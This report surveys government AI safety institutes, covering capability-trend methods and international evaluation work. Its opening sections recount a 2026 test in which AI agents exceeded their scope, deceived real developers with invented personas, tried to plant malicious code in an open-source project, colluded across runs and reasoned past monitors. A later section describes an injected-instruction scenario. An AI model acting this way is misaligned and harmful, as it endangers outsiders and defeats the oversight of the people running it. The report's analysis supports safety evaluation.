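UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers a late July 2026 test that compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It wrongly concluded that this would give it control of a machine inside the range. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent had found two developers, neither connected to UK AISI, through chance matches with details of the test. It invented people to vouch for its code, sent the developers deceptive messages and files, and hid instructions meant for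 AI coding assistants.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the code was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent denied this from one account and defended itself from another. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in his own sandbox, with Claude helping to evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the code.

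Agents in separate runs also helped each other. One left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This makes the models harder to compare. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, but some of the nine may have gone wrong because of what an earlier agent left behind. The Hacker News adds that UK AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

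UK AISI discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

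Before publishing its account on 4 August, UK AISI told GitHub, the site that hosts the project, about the incident. They worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. UK AISI also contacted other affected people and organisations. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

### Why the agent attacked

UK AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own set-up. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's intended scope. The institute had not told agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. But the error in the instructions cannot fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to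 solve the task properly.

Mythos 5's reasoning casts doubt on the excuse that it thought its targets were part of the exercise. It called them "personas", but its reasoning, quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, also includes the line "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that excuse by returning to the moment just before the agent submitted the malicious code. The team inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the summary of earlier work that a model relies on in long tasks. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. The team then let the model continue, while a simulator without internet access made up the results of its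 commands. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A mistake about who the targets were therefore explains little of the behaviour, although a model's answers to questions may not reveal what causes its actions during a task.

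Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching conclusions that let it carry on with the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. The team identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. If they were ordinary errors, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion, and a more capable model should have made fewer.

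The team suspects that training put too much weight on completing tasks, but it can't check this without more information about Anthropic's training. If the team is right, monitors that read a model's reasoning are less reliable. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions.

Anthropic also analysed the UK AISI transcripts and replayed the run from one point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

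### Simulating the same behaviour in GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI then tested whether other models would do the same thing in other situations. It automatically generated 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran each challenge five times on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, with the company's filters switched off (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*).

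Astra carried its attack through to the final stage, trying to deliver malicious code to an outside project, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The October investigation used the same kind of test on eight models:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
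|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

On the ten challenges where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs. That fell to 4 of 49 when the team added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope". Every evaluator can easily take this precaution, but an 8% failure rate is too high for it to be the only one.

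Astra also asked permission for specific actions in 82% of its runs on those ten challenges. It always received the default message in Inspect's built-in agent, an automatic instruction to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. Evaluators who keep this default are therefore giving agents a reply that can be taken as approval.

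The main weakness of these results is that Astra often suspected a simulation. In 89% of the October runs, its reasoning included a claim that its command results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It might behave better if it thought real people were involved. Some of its suspicions were unfounded. It once dismissed a 64-character code as fake after counting only 63 characters. Souly and colleagues point out that attacking an out-of-scope target breaks the instructions whether or not the target is real. This is a good reason to worry about Astra's obedience, but it doesn't show how often the model would attack real people.

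The newer Anthropic models may have scored low because they often recognised that the test was about their behaviour. Scores also depend on the choice of scenarios. eWeek reports that in an Anthropic assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with 0.3% in UK AISI's narrower measure.

### Security changes and readiness for incidents

After the incident, UK AISI said it would require staff to justify internet access. It began giving its cyber ranges the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had, and building monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. It also added checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. By the time iTnews reported on the incident, UK AISI had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for earlier cases.

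On 1 October the institute published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the institute had decided to run future evaluations without internet access. That may make some tests less realistic, but a December test shows that offline tests can still be informative. UK AISI's new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, with the internet off, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't interrupted. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

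The institute had made another set-up error, though. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This made the test easier than intended, but it did not expose anyone outside the range because the range was offline. Evaluators will keep making such mistakes, so they need containment that still works when part of the set-up is wrong.

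In autumn 2026, NIST published key practices for incident readiness in training and evaluation, and Japan's institute has its own guidance on incidents. NIST's practices would not have bound UK AISI in July, but readiness is a useful standard for judging its performance. UK AISI could stop every run within an hour, and its transcripts were detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. But it wasn't ready to notice the problem. Agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days before a general security alarm went off.

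UK AISI has also agreed to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review of its conduct. Anthropic's researchers have already analysed the transcripts, but they were assessing their own company's model.

### Does government testing create the danger or reveal it?

Outside evidence makes it very unlikely that UK AISI staged the incident, though the question is reasonable because an institute that looks for dangers has something to gain from finding one. Demir argued with the agent in public, the maintainer rejected the agent's code, and Anthropic analysed the transcripts even though they reflected badly on its own model. The weaker suspicion that the institute built a test likely to go wrong is partly right, since UK AISI concedes that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

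Testing highly capable agents is dangerous whether a government or a company does it. UK AISI's test endangered people who had nothing to do with it, and the institute acknowledges that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. Companies have had the same trouble. OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face that same month, and Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration in an outside partner's tests for the four incidents in which its models reached the open internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar behaviour on the same day as UK AISI. UK AISI's mistake was still less excusable in one respect, because it had opened the connection on purpose.

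UK AISI interprets the incident more favourably, as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. The incident did reveal an agent deceiving real people at length, which the institute had never seen before. But the test was measuring hacking ability, and Demir probably spotted the malicious code before the institute did. Anthropic had also disclosed three of its own incidents a few days earlier, so UK AISI was not the only organisation to find that agents would attack real targets.

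The follow-up simulations are much better evidence for the institute's value. UK AISI turned the incident into a repeatable test and found, before Astra's release, that it attacked more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI included results from an early version of the test in its safety documentation for Astra. As in its safeguard tests, the institute could compare models from competing companies, some before release, and it did so without putting outsiders at risk as the incident had.

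## Measuring capability trends across many models

An aggregate trend summarises how the results of many models change over time, usually as a line on a chart of results by model release date. Suppose the best available model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks one January and 40% the next. The 40% is one model's score, and the gain of 20 percentage points a year is a trend. Predicting 60% for the following January would be a forecast, based on the further assumption that whatever drove the gain will continue. The forecast could be wrong even if the score and the trend are right, for example because the unsolved tasks are much harder than the solved ones.

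To help governments prepare, UK AISI tracks how quickly AI models are improving at hacking. It fits a curve to past results, but warns that the curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI published its first public account of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report covers more than 30 systems that the institute tested over two years. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that the report was meant to "cut through hype and misinformation".

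For most charts, UK AISI staff ran each model ten times on each task and averaged its success rates across tasks. They then drew a line showing the best result to date, which rises only when a new model beats the record. The charts don't name models or developers, because the institute wanted to show broad trends rather than rank companies.

A line tracking the best score so far can rise by luck. If three models each have a true success rate of 50%, and their scores have a standard error of 4 points, the highest score will be about 53% on average. Other features of the report probably make progress look slower than it was. For example, UK AISI tested later versions of some models released before 2025 but plotted the results at the original release dates, which makes the older models look better than they were.

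Improvements in testing can also be mistaken for improvements in models. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the agent software around one leading model, and its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also reached 25% success with only about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. If testers give each new model better software than the old ones had, part of the measured trend comes from the software.

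The table compares some of the report's main figures with what the institute has published since.

| Measure | *Trends Report*, December 2025 | Later UK AISI result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023, over 40% by mid-2025 | None on the same tasks |
| Expert-level hacking tasks | First success in 2025 | 73% success for Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
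| Attack on a simulated network | Low success after the easiest of the three stages reported | Complete attacks on two networks by May 2026 |
| Doubling time for the length of hacking tasks | About 8 months | 4.7 months, February 2026 |
| Open-ended biology questions | Best model 60% above experts | None on the same questions |
| Self-replication tasks | From 5% to 60% success in two years | None on the same tasks |
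| Lag of open models behind closed ones | 4 to 8 months, from outside data | 4 to 7 months, for hacking only |

Later results surpassed the hacking figures within five months. UK AISI has published no newer figures for software, biology and self-replication, so the existing ones are best treated as minimums, since the best score on a fixed test can't fall. When the report came out, the UK government stressed that the figures came from "controlled tests, not real-world use".

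Some of the report's most quoted findings aren't trends. One compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to get past the later model's. But UK AISI found that basic, widely available methods worked on some models just as recent as the later one. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. How much developers spend on safeguards seems to matter more than when a model was released.

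The report also includes a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% of whom had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. One survey can't show whether that share is rising. UK AISI also found that between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of newly published tools connecting AI agents to financial services let the agents carry out actions such as transferring assets instead of only reading data. This trend describes the tools people build for agents rather than what the models can do.

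UK AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but it had listed no second edition among its posts by 25 November 2026, almost a year after the first. It has instead published trend research on single subjects. The newest, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), tracks how easily a monitor could catch an agent doing something undesirable. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

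### Cyber time horizons

UK AISI measures each model's cyber time horizon as well as its success rate, because a success rate doesn't show how hard the tasks were and stops being useful once models solve nearly all of them. The time horizon is how long an expert would need to do the hacking tasks that the model completes 80% of the time.

The institute calculates horizons and their trend as follows:

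1. Staff give each task a length. They timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
2. They run a model on all the tasks, using simple agent software and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. They use the model's success rates on short and long tasks to estimate the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time.
4. They repeat this for the models that led the field at different times and fit an exponential curve to the results. The curve gives a doubling time.

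Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning UK AISI would expect it to succeed 80% of the time on tasks like these that would take an expert 16 minutes. Each task tests a skill in isolation, so a longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean the model could attack a whole company.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second.

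Different start dates, as well as new results, may explain the change. The 8-month figure in the *Trends Report* came from a chart that began in early 2023, whereas the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. If progress sped up when they appeared, starting the trend line then would shorten the doubling time even without any newer models.

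The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But this doesn't test whether the task lengths are right. If experts overestimated every task by the same proportion, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. If they overestimated mainly the long tasks, the newest models' horizons would be inflated most, and progress would look faster than it is. The institute can't rule this out because it has only a few human timings for its longest tasks.

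Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. UK AISI can't tell whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its test didn't have enough tasks that were hard for them. The longest task would take an expert only 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once the institute removed the token limit. When a model succeeds at every task length, testers can find a minimum for its horizon but not the length at which it would start to fail.

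UK AISI says that without the token limit, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. Because the limit holds success rates down, the horizons are better for comparing models than for judging what an attacker could do, especially since larger token budgets lengthen them and steepen the trend. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but someone has to build them and find experts willing to do timed work for days.

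### How far open-weight models lag

Defenders can use the lag of open-weight models to estimate how long they have before hacking abilities that only closed models have now become available to anyone.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. Staff matched each open model with a closed one of similar ability, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

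The headline range leaves out a result from the simulated network, where DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 is seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even when it came out, so DeepSeek's lag there must have been more than seven months. UK AISI gives less weight to the network tests because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

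Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag has probably narrowed, at least on short tasks, but the new range overlaps the old one and is based on two models. Giving the models 20 times as many tokens and the full set of 96 tasks produced the same matches, so the result doesn't depend on the low token budget.

The open models in the study had caught up with closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview in April. UK AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. An equally capable open model therefore won't necessarily arrive between August and November, as a lag of 4 to 7 months would imply.

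A lag measured in months also doesn't account for price. At the developers' advertised rates, a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which might make up for some of the difference in ability.

### CAISI's single scale

CAISI measures trends by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Simple averages of the scores would not work, because models released years apart have often been tested on different benchmarks, and 60% on an easy benchmark may show less ability than 40% on a hard one.

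Its method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

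If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% probability of solving the task. The probability rises towards 100% as ability increases and falls towards zero as difficulty increases. CAISI starts with a table of which models solved which tasks, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit it. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty. Models that have never taken the same test can still be placed on one scale, as long as results from enough other models link the tests.

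The version in CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covers 35 models and 15 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks are older ones that CAISI keeps in the calculation.

CAISI reports ability in points. As in chess Elo ratings, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. A lead of 200 points therefore multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 3.16 to 1 and its chance is 3.16/4.16, or about 76%.

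The same lead matters less on tasks that are very easy for both models:

| Weaker model's chance | Chance for a model 200 points ahead |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 97% |

In May 2026, CAISI put Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, each with a margin of about 28 points. At those scores, Opus should succeed about 76% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

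CAISI draws one straight trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. A model counts as leading if it scored higher than every earlier model from its country. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, which was about 8 months in May.

The scale also gives some support to UK AISI's finding of a jump in hacking ability. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, 261 more than Opus 4.6, which came out about two months earlier. That lead means its odds of solving a task were about 4.5 times as high. CAISI's tests included hacking puzzles, but GPT-5.5 was also well ahead in software engineering and abstract reasoning, so its overall lead reflects more than hacking.

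### What a single number hides

CAISI's formula assumes that ability is one quantity, so the more capable of two models should be more likely to succeed at every task. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 don't fit this well. Opus scored far higher on abstract reasoning (63% to 46%) and on CAISI's private software test, PortBench (60% to 44%), but DeepSeek scored slightly higher on all three mathematics tests.

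DeepSeek led Opus by only one to five percentage points on these tests, which have between 30 and 58 problems each, so chance may explain its leads. But the formula predicts that Opus would lead. DeepSeek got 96% or 97% on each test, so Opus, which is 199 points stronger on the scale, should have got about 99% if the problems were equally hard. It got between 92% and 95%. The two models seem to have different strengths, which the single scale averages into a lead for Opus. CAISI partly deals with this by fitting a separate scale for hacking.

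The mathematics tests are also too easy. In CAISI's July results, all five models listed scored at least 95% on every test. At that level, a large difference in ability changes the score by only two or three points. GPT-5.5 got every problem right on one test, and from that test alone the formula would estimate its ability as infinite, but harder tests keep the estimate finite. UK AISI's time horizons have the same problem at the top of the range, and both institutes need harder tasks to fix it.

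The choice of benchmarks also affects the scale. In May, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, so abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek did badly, counted for a fifth of the total. The 15 benchmarks it described in July include no test of abstract reasoning but do include ExploitBench, the new test of browser attacks. A model's position relative to its rivals can therefore change between charts even if the model hasn't changed. Although CAISI chose its May suite in advance, another reasonable suite might have produced a different lag.

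CAISI also used item response theory to fill in a missing result. It ran DeepSeek on some of the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated its performance on the rest, which gave a score of 32%. This is a sensible way to save money if the model performs on the other puzzles as its ability would predict. But the 32% isn't independent evidence that the method works, because the method produced it. Using a small set of tests creates a similar weakness. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the way the model was hosted limited the two institutes to a selective set of hacking tests. They applied the method to those tests, and NIST calls the results preliminary.

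Outsiders can check only parts of either institute's work. CAISI names its models, explains its formula and uses mostly public benchmarks, so another team could run many of the same tests. But its July assessment lists average scores for five models, while the calculation needs results on individual tasks for all 35. The *Trends Report* is harder to check because its models are anonymous and many of its tests are private. A reader can't compare a point on its charts with anyone else's result for the same model, or tell whether a rising line reflects the whole industry or one company. UK AISI's 2026 posts on hacking name models, which makes them more useful to other researchers than the report they update.

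### Comparison with METR and Epoch

METR developed the time-horizon method that UK AISI uses and applies it mainly to software tasks. From METR's results, UK AISI calculated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This is close to UK AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking tasks. The agreement makes it less likely that an odd choice of hacking tasks produced the trend. It is weaker evidence that the method is sound, because any flaw in using human working time to measure difficulty would affect both estimates.

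That flaw could be serious, since some tasks that are quick for humans are hard for models, and some slow ones are easy. CAISI avoids it by working out difficulty from the models' successes and failures, which also saves the cost of timing experts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The drawback is that scores on such scales have no meaning outside them, so it is easier for an official to picture a task that takes an expert two hours than an ability of 1,260.

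Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier vary more. The *Trends Report* found a lag of 4 months on an index of mostly short tests in subjects such as mathematics and coding, but up to 8 months on METR's tasks, which include much longer ones. UK AISI suggested that developers behind the frontier may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks. Its later hacking tests fit the second explanation better. They were private, so developers could hardly have tuned for them, and open models still lagged further behind on the simulated network than on the short tasks. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of 4 months, but closer in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was 6 months old. The longer estimates are therefore more useful for planning against long attacks that models carry out on their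 own, and the shorter ones for planning against criminals who get help with single steps.

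## The institutes of Japan, Singapore, Korea, Canada and France

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France also have institutes in the International Network, the group of government AI institutes founded in November 2024. All five are smaller than UK AISI, though their sizes are hard to compare, and all depend on organisations that existed before them. Canada's institute has C$50m over five years, an average of C$10m a year, which is less than a tenth of UK AISI's annual budget. The French institute is not a separate legal entity, so it cannot employ staff itself.

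### Japan

The Japan AI Safety Institute draws staff from the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on computer security. For example, one biography published by the institute lists a chief researcher's posts in both. The institute writes mainly for companies that develop AI or build services on it, and most of its published work is practical advice.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide sets out what to test. Slides from the institute list six elements of AI safety, such as fairness and privacy, and ten perspectives for evaluations, including toxic output, misinformation, robustness and data quality. A bank using the guide to test a customer chatbot would check the quality of the chatbot's data and whether users could get it to produce insults.

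The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) explains how to test a system's defences from an attacker's point of view. In March 2025 the institute added a worked example. Staff attacked a system that used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents and bases its answer on them, and they published a detailed procedure and the records from the exercise. NIST's AI 800-1 lists the records a red team should keep, but a company new to red teaming may learn more from a completed set. Early in 2025 the institute also did a preliminary study of how to automate red teaming.

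Its most original work is about what to do after something goes wrong. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) builds on NIST's guidance for computer-security incidents, which it divides into four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and follow-up. AI-IRS, short for AI Incident Response System, keeps these stages and adds two criteria:

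- **Observability** is how far people can monitor a system's data flows, internal state and reasons for its decisions in real time. Detection and analysis depend on it.
- **Controllability** is how far people can limit the effects of the system's behaviour, preferably by isolating only the faulty part. Containment and recovery depend on it.

Together they give four possible situations:

| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
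|---|---|---|
| Observable | Ideal: staff can find the fault and isolate it | Limited control: staff can see the fault but cannot intervene |
| Unobservable | Limited observation: staff can stop the system but don't know the cause, so they tend to stop too much | Unmanaged: staff can do neither |

In one imaginary case, a company's planning agent reads an outside report that contains hidden instructions and orders an unauthorised shipment in the middle of the night. In the unmanaged version, staff notice only after the goods have gone. The model's developer says the model is normal, the company that supplied the agent calls the command unexpected, and nobody finds the cause. In the ideal version, monitoring software finds the instructions in the report, and a control system blocks the shipment while other operations continue.

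In UK AISI's incident of July 2026, the institute could stop its tests quickly but was slow to notice the problem, which would count as limited observation under AI-IRS. Its response was broad: it stopped all its runs, which was sensible while staff didn't know which ones were affected. It could still reconstruct the events from its transcripts. An organisation can evidently be good at explaining an incident afterwards but bad at noticing it, so it would be better to assess the two abilities separately.

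AI-IRS would also use an AI system, called an "incident judge", to infer the cause of an AI incident and decide how much to contain. In one hypothetical case, the judge finishes the whole response before any person intervenes. But an agent's bad reasoning could mislead such a judge, just as it would probably have misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

The institute calls AI-IRS a conceptual framework and expects to publish implementation guides later. The book is guidance rather than research, because it contains no experiment showing that organisations using the framework recover faster.

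### Singapore

Singapore's institute combines a government agency with a university centre. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which develops and partly regulates the country's digital economy, leads on policy and international work. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University leads the technical work with IMDA. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the centre has a S$50m grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. The grant began in October 2022, before the institute existed, and also covers research on other "trust technologies", so the figure overstates what Singapore spends on AI safety. IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety* (2026) presents the combination of research, policy and industry as an alternative to importing American or European models of governance.

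Singapore's AI Safety Institute specialises in how AI behaves across languages and cultures. This work grew out of a late 2024 exercise that IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* describes as the first multilingual and multicultural AI safety red teaming exercise focused on Asia-Pacific. In the 2026 challenge, participants from 14 countries tried to get AI applications to leak data in English and regional languages. A summary of the results, which appears alongside the institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), lists inconsistent security behaviour and inadequate protection across languages. A company that tests its chatbot only in English could therefore miss leaks that occur in other languages.

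The institute has also examined the tools used for such tests. It worked with Canada's institute to study whether language models that grade answers do so consistently across languages. If a grader were more lenient in Malay than in English, for example, a model could seem safer in Malay even if it behaved the same in both. The institute also worked with Japan's institute on translating local safety benchmarks.

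Singapore's institute also focuses more than UK AISI or CAISI on testing complete applications. An application adds instructions, documents, tools and filters to a model, and any of these can cause a failure that a test of the model alone would miss. The Singapore institute advises evaluators to identify the application's specific risks, build a realistic environment and representative data, and measure how the system reached a result as well as the result itself, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

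For this work, the institute can use Project Moonshot, a government-backed, open-source testing tool from the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up. The institute used it for multilingual tests of agents, and the Japan AI Safety Institute mentions it in a summary of its red-teaming guide. Because Moonshot is public, companies can also use it to run their own tests.

### Korea

Korea's institute opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory. The OECD notes that the country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute. The institute therefore has a basis in statute, which the American centre lacks.

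The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives the institute the job of defining which risks need managing at national level. Its examples, which are close to UK AISI's priorities, include models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight. But the Korean institute's most detailed published experiment, run with Singapore's institute, is about ordinary office work.

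*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would leak confidential information when nobody was trying to make them. Each institute designed six tasks. In one of Singapore's, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting also recorded that the agent's employer was considering suing the other company, a fact the agent had to share only with colleagues. In one of Korea's, an agent had to pass a customer's details to two business partners, each of which was allowed to see different information.

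Both institutes then tested the same three unnamed models on all 12 tasks, running each task ten times. Each institute built its own testing software, and Korea's was built on Inspect. The agents worked with copies of common office tools, although Korea's Slack tool connected to a real workspace. Another model played the user, who gave brief answers and left the agent to ask for what it needed.

The same additional model graded each run against a list of yes-or-no questions. The team kept these factual, for example by asking whether an email contained an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it contained anything sensitive. Some questions covered whether the agent had done the task, and others whether it had handled the data properly. If an agent never sent an email, questions about leaks in it counted as "not applicable", so that the agent didn't get credit for safety by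 failing the task.

No model completed every task correctly and safely. Across the published results, agents met every requirement of the task in a total of 387 runs, but handled the data safely in only 189 of those. A company that checked only task completion would therefore have missed a data-handling failure in about half of the successful runs.

The table shows the share of runs without any data-handling failure. Each cell lists the result from Singapore's software first and the result from Korea's second.

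| Model | Singapore's tasks | Korea's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 52%, 57% | 46%, 40% |
| B (closed) | 100%, 98% | 60%, 53% |
| C (open-weight) | 55%, 47% | 37%, 38% |

Model B looked almost perfectly safe on Singapore's tasks but mishandled data in 40% to 47% of runs on Korea's. The kind of work may explain the difference, since four of Korea's six tasks involved turning internal material into something public, such as a help page. If Singapore had run only its own tasks, it might have concluded that Model B could be trusted with confidential data.

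The two sets of software gave similar safety results but sometimes different competence results. On Singapore's tasks, Model B did everything required in 58% of runs with Singapore's software and 35% with Korea's. Small differences in how an agent receives its tools and talks to the user can evidently change the results a lot.

The study's twelve tasks can't represent all office work, and readers can't check a result against a named product. The researchers also found that the automatic grader sometimes interpreted questions differently from how they were meant, and that some agents behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation.

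Korea has produced several other safety tests that aren't the institute's work, even when they come from the same laboratory. ETRI released HoliSafe-Bench, a test for models that handle images and text, through its own national research projects. *AssurAI* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset built by other Korean organisations, which covers 35 kinds of risk in Korean and includes more than text. The institute has published much less under its own name. Its director has also announced a Korean translation of the International AI Safety Report, according to KDI, a public policy institute, but this isn't new research.

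### Canada

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is an office within the federal department for innovation. (It also abbreviates its name to CAISI, but it is separate from the American centre.) Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes two streams of research:

- The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, awards grants to outside experts, who propose their own projects.
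- The National Research Council (NRC), the government's main research organisation, carries out projects that the government directs.

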